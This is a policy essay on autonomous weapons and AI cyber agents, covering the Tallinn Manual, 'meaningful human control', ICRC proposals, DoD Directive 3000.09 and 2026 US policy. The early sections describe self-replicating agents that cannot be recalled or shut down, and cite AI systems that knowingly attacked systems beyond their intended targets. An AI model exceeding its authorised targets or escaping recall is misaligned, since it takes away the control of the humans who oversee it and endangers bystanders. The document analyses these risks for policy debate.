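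The main problem with self-spreading code is how fast it multiplies. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one becomes 64 in an hour and 4,096 in two. An officer who notices a mistake after two hours has thousands of copies to recall. Programmers can add a kill switch, such as an instruction to stop if a certain web address exists, but a copy that has crossed into an isolated network cannot look the address up. Code can also spread itself but act only under set conditions, as did Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

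An agent told to disable the air-defence network might erase the radar software, change the operators' passwords or cut the power to their building. The person who activated the agent approved each of these methods unless someone ruled it out, and cutting the power would also affect anyone else who uses the building. An agent may be easier to stop than a worm, though. Many agents depend on a large language model running on a distant server, so shutting off the server stops them, but this doesn't work on an agent that carries its own model.

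ECHOTRIBBLE may end up combining an agent's autonomy with a worm's ability to spread. Stanciuc describes an example from the Army's slides in which the software starts on a single laptop, looks for neighbouring devices, and produces versions of itself for a Windows PC, an iPad and an Apple desktop.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Many cyber operations are not attacks in the legal sense. The usual reference is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by experts invited by the cyber defence centre CCDCOE. It defines a cyber attack as an operation, offensive or defensive, that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Copying an army's files is therefore not an attack, but using a computer to open a dam's gates is one if people live downstream, even though the code itself harms only software.

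The experts disagreed about whether equipment that stops working but is physically intact has been damaged. Most would say it has if physical parts must be replaced to get it running, and some would also count having to reinstall the operating system. Most did not regard data as an "object", so deleting files would not be an attack unless it had some further effect. Among governments, France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily, while Israel has said it looks for expected physical damage. Wiping the air-defence computers would be an attack under France's test, but might not be under Israel's if the crews could reload the software by morning.

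The classification matters because the main rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern "attacks". On a narrow reading, an agent that erased a city's tax records might not have attacked a civilian object at all, although a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians would remain. (An "armed attack", which entitles a state to use force in self-defence, is a separate and much higher threshold.)

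Agents make the test harder to apply. The test depends on what someone can reasonably expect, and an officer who approves only a goal has to predict which method the agent will choose. Changing the radar crews' passwords would probably not be an attack, but cutting power to a building with a clinic on the ground floor probably would be. The officer can settle the question in advance only by forbidding the methods that might hurt someone.

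### Whether weapons and cyber tools need one rule

People who want the same human-control rule for autonomous weapons and cyber operations point to speed, spread and uncertain effects. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to "neutralize threats" is "incredibly dangerous". He pointed to AI systems that had knowingly attacked systems other than their intended targets. Stanciuc quotes one expert who warns, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" An agent might decide in a fraction of a second to go through a server in a neutral country, the kind of decision the State and Defense Departments spent much of 2022 arguing over.

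The uncertainty comes partly from the way computers depend on one another. A pilot can see that a warehouse stands beside a school, but an intruder looking at a server may not know that a hospital's pharmacy uses it.

Those who would keep separate rules reply that cyber operations seldom kill and that their effects, unlike those of an explosion, can often be reversed, for example by switching a network back on. This argument holds up well for tools that only block access for a while. It is weaker for tools that erase data, since recovery then depends on whether the victim has a working backup, which the attacker may not know. Even when data can be recovered, a patient can die while hospital staff are restoring the records.

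The case for letting software act without human approval is stronger in defence. If the number of machines infected by an intruder's code doubles every ten minutes, it quadruples during a 20-minute wait for an analyst to approve a response. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying after an exercise with technology companies that AI could not be "just about augmenting the human", or the Army would fall further behind. The Army's principal cyber adviser told an audience that agents under Project Griffin, the Army's plan for defensive agents, would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", DefenseScoop reported. An agent that disconnects an infected Army laptop from an Army network affects only Army property, and the Army can reconnect the laptop if the agent was wrong.

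This argument does not apply to an agent on somebody else's network. Its operators know less about what the machines there do, cannot repair what the agent breaks and may be unable to recall it. This is true even when the mission is defensive. If an American agent follows an intruder back to a server and disables it, that server may belong to a dentist whose computer the intruder had hijacked.

Removing the cyber exclusion from Directive 3000.09 would change less than either side tends to assume. The directive already exempts some systems from senior review. These include supervised systems that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Many cyber agents might qualify for one of these exemptions, but they would still have to allow for human judgment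 and stay within the directive's limits on time and area. An "area" means little on a network, so someone would have to rewrite that limit as a list of machines or owners.

Expected harm would be a better dividing line than the word "cyber", and the US government already uses it for private companies. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum allowing companies to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. The centre that approves these operations may not authorise any that could kill or seriously injure someone, or that could amount to a use of force, according to Steptoe's *White House establishes new program for private sector cyber operations*. The military could hardly accept the same ban, because it sometimes intends such harm. It could instead require a person to approve each operation that risks such harm, and let agents act alone where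 the likely damage is small and repairable. This rule would leave Project Griffin mostly free to act alone, but would seldom allow that for an agent that copied itself through an unfamiliar network, because nobody could predict which machines it would reach.

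## The view that a person must control every attack

Many governments, the ICRC and a coalition of campaign groups want a treaty that keeps people in control of every attack a weapon carries out. They usually call this standard "meaningful human control". It requires a person to know enough about a particular attack to judge it, and to have the time and power to act on that judgment. The person does not have to steer the weapon all the way to its target or approve each shot.

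### How the standard began

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, the British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister told the British Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, without human approval. The ministry considered this "entirely legal" if the drone's control system properly assessed the law's principles. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that people always set some of a weapon's parameters, and that this alone is not enough control. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

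Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, soon used similar language, telling the Human Rights Council that people must keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

At first the group asked for three things: adequate information, a deliberate human act to start the attack, and someone accountable for the result. Article 36 (2016) kept accountability and expanded the rest:

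- **Understanding of the weapon.** It behaves predictably and seldom fails, and its users know how it works, including which objects it might wrongly treat as targets.
- **Information about the target and setting.** The user knows what the attack is for, what the explosive will do, and whether civilians are nearby.
- **Time to judge.** A person decides to start the attack while that information is still accurate.
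- **Power to intervene.** If the weapon runs for long enough that the situation may change, someone may need to be able to stop it.

The Ukrainian crew at Borysivka met most of these conditions, but could no longer intervene once the drone lost its signal. At Chasiv Yar, if the drone maker's account is right, people could not intervene and had no information about the individual targets.

The phrase "over individual attacks" matters as much as the word "meaningful". One attack can include several targets, but if an army may call a week-long hunt across a province "an attack", a single decision at the start would cover every strike in it. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the term in this way. A commander might then approve an operation because its overall results looked acceptable, even if some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research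 institute, observed that others often left out "over individual attacks", and people came to disagree about whether they were discussing control over a weapon, its main functions or each attack.

Critics also complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments defined the control they wanted. This is a fair defence of the word, but until they define that control, a government can endorse the phrase without committing itself to much.

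### Two bans and a set of limits

In May 2021 the ICRC turned the general idea into a proposal to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. A weapon counts as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, within limits. The right-hand column below gives examples for a drone that hunts radars.

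| Limit | What the ICRC proposes | What it might mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | For example, only objects that are military by nature | Air-defence radars, but not an airport radar that the army has borrowed |
| Area, duration and scale | Small enough for a person to judge a specific attack | One valley, for 20 minutes, with at most two strikes |
| Situation | For example, only places without civilians | No flights over a town |
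| Supervision | A person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time | A working radio link |

Supervision is the hardest limit for armies to meet under radio jamming, which can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. The ICRC's March 2026 paper added that weapons should destroy or disable themselves where necessary, which would help if the link failed. The proposal would leave much of the autonomy that Ukrainian pilots use unrestricted. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because its software locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, so the rules would not cover the Bumblebee's final dive at Borysivka.

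The limits mostly match what armed forces already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that the weapons were spreading into "broader environments". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC wants a ban before that changes, and cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early.

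### Where the supporters differ

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition, bases its position on human control rather than predictability. It and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic propose banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people. Users of the remaining weapons would have to keep meaningful control. A drone that reliably attacks only radars would pass the ICRC's predictability test. It would pass Human Rights Watch's test only if choosing the area and the type of radar counts as meaningful control over the strike.

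The organisation also prefers the term "control" to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because control covers both the judgment and the physical act of preventing harm. An officer may judge correctly that a drone is targeting the wrong truck and still have no way to stop the attack.

The ICRC's wording has moved closer to the campaigners'. Its 2021 recommendations used the phrase "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". By 18 November 2026, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

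A larger difference is when a person must judge. Article 36 argued in 2016 that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgment. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but one that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. Suppose a drone carries six small missiles and finds six radars in an empty desert. Article 36 would want a person to make a new judgment before each strike, unless the six strikes formed a single attack. The ICRC could accept one assessment at activation if the limits were tight and someone supervised, which puts it closer to the Pentagon on this point than the shared slogan suggests.

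The states that want a treaty are even more varied. In 2022 a group of 70 told the UN General Assembly that people must "exert appropriate control, judgment and involvement", a phrase so broad that almost any state could accept it. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not all support the same one. The CCW expert group's draft of December 2025 contained no general ban on weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC nonetheless called the latest draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, while asking for additions. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

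### Why legal judgment may not keep

The legal argument starts from the law of war, which gives duties to people. According to Article 36, a machine carries out a process but never applies a legal rule, and a commander has to judge whether the result will be lawful. But the facts that determine whether it is lawful may change between the weapon's activation and the strike, especially when the target is a person.

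The ICRC gives several examples. A soldier who is a lawful target one second may be wounded, and therefore protected, the next. No single gesture counts as surrender everywhere. France and Belgium treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. On a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle can look much like one preparing to fire it. Protection can also depend on a civilian's motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but someone who steals them to help the enemy does not, at least during the theft.

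The ICRC concludes that the user can judge the attack properly only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike, because the user does not know who will trigger the weapon or when. This is usually true of a warship but often not of a person. The ICRC adds that using a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that there are no survivors.

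Commanders can object that they have always had to judge attacks in advance. If a shell takes 40 seconds to land, the gunners cannot respond to a white flag raised after they fire. The law expects them to foresee what they reasonably can, and a drone that searches an evacuated trench for two minutes may not be very different. The ICRC answers that the gunners at least chose a place and a time, whereas the drone's user has to foresee everything anyone in the trench might do. That is a good reason to object to long searches where people may surrender or flee, but a weaker reason to object to a two-minute search, and it hardly applies to a missile battery in a desert.

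Another objection is that people judge badly too. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

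His story shows that a human decision does not rule out error, but one incident cannot show whether software would have done better. In its reply to the British defence ministry, Article 36 argues that no formula fixes how many civilian deaths are "excessive" for a given military gain, so somebody has to make a moral decision and answer for it. This argument does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes, and it is persuasive about who should set the threshold. But if software could apply a threshold set by people and reliably kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision for every strike would lead to more deaths, which would be hard to justify on the legal argument alone.

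### Dignity and the machine's choice

Some supporters would oppose weapons that target people even if the machines never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* treats human dignity as a concern that is most acute for these weapons. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Everyone, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that others must respect even when they may lawfully kill that person.
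2. Respecting it requires a decision by someone who understands what it means to end a life and is free to refuse.
3. Software that matches sensor readings to a target profile neither understands this nor can refuse on moral grounds.
4. Letting software choose whom to kill therefore wrongs the victim, even if the strike is lawful and accurate.

The second step also rules out token human involvement. An operator who approves 80 targets an hour by clicking on coloured boxes has not considered any of the people inside them. Article 36 likewise argues that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without real awareness, is not control.

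Soldiers, however, already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery battery may shell a crossroads all night to stop the enemy from using it, killing whoever happens to be there. If dignity requires a decision about each victim, such shelling is wrong too. A supporter can reply that the gunners chose that crossroads and could have stopped at any time, while the person who launched an autonomous weapon left the choice of victims to a machine. But the gunners did not choose their victims either, so the supporter still has to explain why selection by software is worse than selection by chance.

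One possible objection to letting a weapon select people as targets is that its target profile makes being a certain kind of person the trigger for death. This fits the ICRC's proposal, which would ban profiles of people but allow a drone to attack a radar and kill its crew. The crew, however, would also die without anyone having made a decision about them as individuals. Supporters can reply that these deaths are a consequence of destroying a military object, and many moral traditions distinguish such deaths from those that result from targeting people. Someone who rejects that distinction will find the proposed ban either too narrow or unjustified.

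Bystanders also have dignity. If an autonomous weapon spared ten civilians whom a tired gunner would have killed, a supporter of the ban would have to explain why the manner of a soldier's death matters more than the civilians' lives. Some supporters would accept those deaths, as people accept the harm that can follow from refusing to torture. Better test results for the weapons would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about moral priorities.

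### What the public thinks

Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the treaties on war, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Supporters of a ban argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, that the public conscience condemns machines that kill without human control, and that such killing is therefore already unlawful or ought to be. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon. Whether the public condemns such machines is partly a factual question, which a survey can help answer.

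*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between January and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), and also rated their agreement with several moral statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives average scores for two of the uses and one of the statements.

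| Country | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
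| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Yet people in all nine countries agreed, most of them strongly, that machines should never make such decisions without human control, which conflicts with the first answer if both are taken literally.

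The question's wording may explain some of this, because it described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which might have made respondents think of a gun shooting down missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive weapon. People also tend to agree with broad moral statements in surveys, so respondents may hold the principle less firmly than the scores above 6 suggest.

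Moral objections to autonomous killing were barely associated with support for the six uses taken together (standardised coefficient −0.02). They were more clearly associated with ratings of the autonomous system (−0.17), but a belief that AI benefits society predicted those ratings about four times as strongly (0.74). These correlations do not show what caused anyone's opinion.

The averages probably overstate support somewhat because they leave out 1,097 people who rated none of the six uses. Most of them said they could not assess the uses, and people with moral objections were more likely to be in this group. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of drone warfare.

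On this evidence, the public is uneasy about autonomous killing but does not clearly condemn it. That weakens the factual claim in the argument from public conscience, at least for defensive systems. It does not affect the argument from dignity, because whether a practice is wrong does not depend on how many people accept it.

The survey does not settle the legal question either. "Public conscience" may mean considered moral conviction, which the statement about life and death arguably measures better than a quick rating of a hypothetical weapon. Lawyers can also look for evidence of public conscience in what governments and humanitarian organisations say. The support of 98 states for a treaty is relevant evidence, but a state can want a new rule without believing that the Martens Clause already provides one.

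## The view that judgment before activation is enough

The United States and several of its allies hold that a person can make all the legally required judgments before a weapon is activated. In their view, the law of war requires attacks to be lawful but does not require a human decision on each shot.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, and Article 36 similarly argues that a machine never applies a legal rule. From this shared premise, Article 36 concludes that a person must judge each attack using current facts, while the Pentagon concludes that the test is whether the person who used the weapon acted reasonably, given what the weapon would probably do.

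Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers hidden in a desert valley. She knows from tests how often her drone's software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Two days of surveillance have shown no civilian traffic away from the valley's one road. She confines the drone to the valley for 30 minutes and forbids it to strike near the road. Before activating the drone, she has settled what may be attacked, weighed the risk to civilians and taken precautions. Someone watching a video feed might still catch a mistake, but the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and radio jamming may make a live feed impossible.

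She may also have judged better than a person at the end of the process would. An operator with three seconds and a blurred picture decides closer to the time of the strike but may know much less about the valley. This is a good reply to the view that a later decision is a better one, but it works only if the limits are tight. It seems much weaker for a drone that searches a province for a week.

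### Who holds the view

Michael Schmitt, the lawyer who directed the Tallinn Manual project, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, set out the legal case in 2013. They argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the law governs how people use them. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued the same year for adapting existing law gradually instead of banning the weapons.

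Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's autonomy policy when it was reissued in 2023, puts more weight on accountability. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he writes that the right approach is to keep humans responsible through the chain of command, but that this works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. The approach also requires someone who can be blamed. If a swarm breaks the law while hunting down scattered tanks, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

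Governments differ more in wording than in policy. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight". Other British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context, so Britain can sound as if it belongs to either camp. In 2023, Australia joined the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the CCW that treated limits on targets, time and area as ways of complying with existing law. Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025.

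Russia also says that existing law is enough. It has told the CCW's expert group that each state should choose its own form of human control and that direct control is only one option. It regards terms such as "meaningful" as political. Under Russia's approach, it would be very hard to show that any government had fallen short. The American standard is vague too, but it comes with published design rules and named officials who must apply them.

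Russia has also said that an operator should be able to change a weapon's mode or shut it down. That is hard to reconcile with Ukrainian intelligence's account of the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Just Security reports that the V2U can work where radio control fails and can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in describing Russian weapons this way, but an operator cannot shut down a drone by radio where no signal reaches it.

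### The directive's design rules

Directive 3000.09 turns the American view into rules for designers, testers and commanders. Above all, it requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting.

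The rules on testing are more definite. The valley drone would have to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, such as parking plywood launchers in the open. Testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour and retest the software after any changes. Operators would need a display that shows what the drone is doing and which actions are left to them, and clear steps for turning the drone's functions on and off.

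In 2012, the US Department of Defense wrote that such measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 it changed this to providing "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more honest about software that nobody can test in every situation, but it also sets a lower standard. The department now defines minimising failure as cutting unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it lets officials decide what level is acceptable.

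The next rule limits the time and area in which the weapon can operate. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added geography and other constraints. If the drone cannot finish within its 30 minutes, or wind carries it out of the valley, it must break off or go back to an operator. But the limits have to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so the rule holds the weapon to what the commander intended without restricting what she can intend. If she allowed a drone to search a province for a week, it could do so without breaking this rule. The law of war and the rules of engagement would have to prevent such an order.

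The 2023 version drops the 2012 rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons. The change makes little difference to those weapons, since one that starts choosing its own targets is no longer semi-autonomous. The old rule never covered fully autonomous weapons. An approved valley drone could therefore lose its link and keep searching for targets, as long as it stayed within its limits. The current text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must address, but it does not prescribe what a weapon should do when they occur.

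### Senior review and the ways around it

The valley drone would also have to pass both rounds of senior review by under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the first, before formal development, they would check its design and test plans. They would ask whether it stops at its limits, whether the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, before any unit received the drone, they would check that tests were complete, operators were trained, lawyers had done a full review, and there was a way to notice when conditions had changed.

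Approval covers a particular use. If the Army later wanted the drone to attack supply lorries as well, the drone would probably have to go through both reviews again. Laboratory work and field experiments need no review, so a prototype can fly for years before the under secretaries review it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | A drone that dives on a vehicle its pilot selected |
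| Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and target only equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
| Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and target only equipment | A gun on a drone boat that shoots at attacking drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that chooses which radar to disrupt |

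The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 text and the easiest to interpret too broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depends on the word "defending". If a drone is in enemy territory, almost any shot it fires could count as self-defence. He imagined a robot dog, armed to protect the supplies it carries, approaching a tank formation. It could fire on the tanks because they are equipment, although tanks usually have people inside.

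The 2023 text also widened the exemption for defending bases, so that the weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing the weapon to keep firing when the network fails and its distant supervisor can no longer see or stop it. That reading is doubtful because the exemption applies only to supervised weapons, whose operators must by definition be able to halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon cut off from its only supervisor hardly meets that definition, but the directive does not specify what it should do.

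The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although a separate passage still requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons. The design rules still apply after a waiver, which covers only the approval process.

Little is known about how often the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The Pentagon has since stopped answering the question, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. No public evidence shows that the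 United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but Just Security notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied it. A law passed in December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some lawmakers may know more.

This secrecy weakens the American case that judgment before activation is enough. Much of that judgment happens in the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

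### Faster adoption in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force". On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In a speech that month, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

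Judging a weapon before activation depends on knowing how it will behave, and there are signs that the Pentagon has limited means of finding out. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

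Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles are also guidance, unlike the directive, which is binding. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, which is a more direct threat to the directive's testing rules.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and also requires a review every year. Previously the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI, which Horowitz sees as continuing the Biden administration's policy.

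The memorandum's definition of controllability could conflict with the view that judgment before activation is enough. The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that with a drone that has lost its link. Officials could reply that the corrective action may come afterwards, by grounding the other drones or correcting their software. The revised directive is supposed to be consistent with the memorandum, so it would be the natural place to settle whether that counts.

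The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the only version outsiders can examine.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. He wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and let troops and engineers adapt weapons quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service is to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

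The directive will apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department. But it requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially, and a unit that rewrites its drones' software every few weeks to counter new jammers could need such reviews often. If so, the Pentagon will have to speed up the reviews, approve broad families of software in advance, or grant more waivers. Approving software before engineers have written it would fit only a very loose idea of prior judgment.

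### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in a different direction in June. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 largely endorses autonomous weapons and tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It would also write the directive's review process into law, and it spells out what human judgment requires. Liang reports that weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
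- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses in a central repository, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The first three requirements go further than the directive, under which only weapons classed as supervised must allow an operator to halt engagements. A strict reading would rule out a drone designed to hunt beyond radio range, however carefully a commander had limited it, while a looser one would require a radio link but accept that it might sometimes fail. Under either reading, the records would help investigators see why the valley drone had struck a lorry, provided the data survived the explosion or the drone had transmitted it beforehand.

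The House committee's version was less demanding: it told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but left the details to the department. The two chambers had to agree on one text, and the bill appears to have remained unsettled well into the autumn. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include such rules. The Pentagon's memo of 30 November also included plans in case Congress did not pass legislation for the new command, which the Senate's draft would have created. It is unclear whether the Senate's rules on supervision and records survived.

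### Whether machines would spare more civilians

Supporters of autonomy also argue that it could save civilian lives. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A car approaching a checkpoint at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 metres in six seconds. A soldier who fears a bomb has those six seconds to decide whether to shoot the driver, perhaps after a night without sleep and a week after losing a friend. A robot doesn't take revenge, and because it has no life to protect, its commanders can order it to hold fire until the car stops or explodes.

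The comparison is partly fair, since soldiers do kill civilians out of fear and exhaustion. But the benefit at the checkpoint comes from putting a machine in the soldier's place, and a person in a bunker could still decide whether it fires. Much of the American case also doesn't require a weapon that chooses its own targets. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States gave examples such as munitions that disarm themselves and software that shows commanders where civilians are. To justify autonomous selection, its supporters would have to show that the machine alone does better than a person with the machine's help.

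No public battlefield data make that comparison. Average error rates could also mislead, because machines running the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 soldiers each misjudge a different scene, the harm is scattered, but if 1,000 drones all mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket tube, the harm falls on one farming district and continues until somebody notices and changes the software. However, that fix improves every drone at once, which no army has been able to do with its soldiers.

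If drones make attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker, commanders may order more of them, and total civilian deaths could rise even as deaths per attack fall. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until machines can meet his standard. The humanitarian argument therefore supports continued testing, but it gives little reason to assume that today's weapons already meet that standard.

### Speed and jamming

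The military argument from speed is strongest in air defence. If 30 missiles come over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, they will arrive in about 90 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot has time to approve only 18. Few supporters of human control would insist on individual approval here, because the targets are missiles and the ship would otherwise be sunk.

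An attacker usually has more time than a defender. A rocket launcher may drive off five minutes after firing, but a 30-second human check still leaves four and a half minutes to strike it. The number of targets is a bigger problem than the speed of each decision. If 200 drones each find a target within the same ten minutes, a lone operator has three seconds per target. Ten operators would have 30 seconds per target, so the apparent need for autonomy is partly a shortage of staff. An army at war may be unable to find those people, but it should then defend skipping the human check as a trade-off rather than claim that the check is physically impossible.

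Jamming is harder to answer, because extra staff cannot restore a radio link. In Ukraine, pilots have dealt with much of the problem by choosing a target first and letting software finish the dive, as Lipa and Bober did at Borysivka. That method needs someone to see the target before the link fails, so it does not work against a launcher hidden 60 kilometres behind the front. There, the choice may be between a drone that searches alone, a barrage of unguided rockets, and no attack. The drone might well be less dangerous than the rockets for anyone living nearby.

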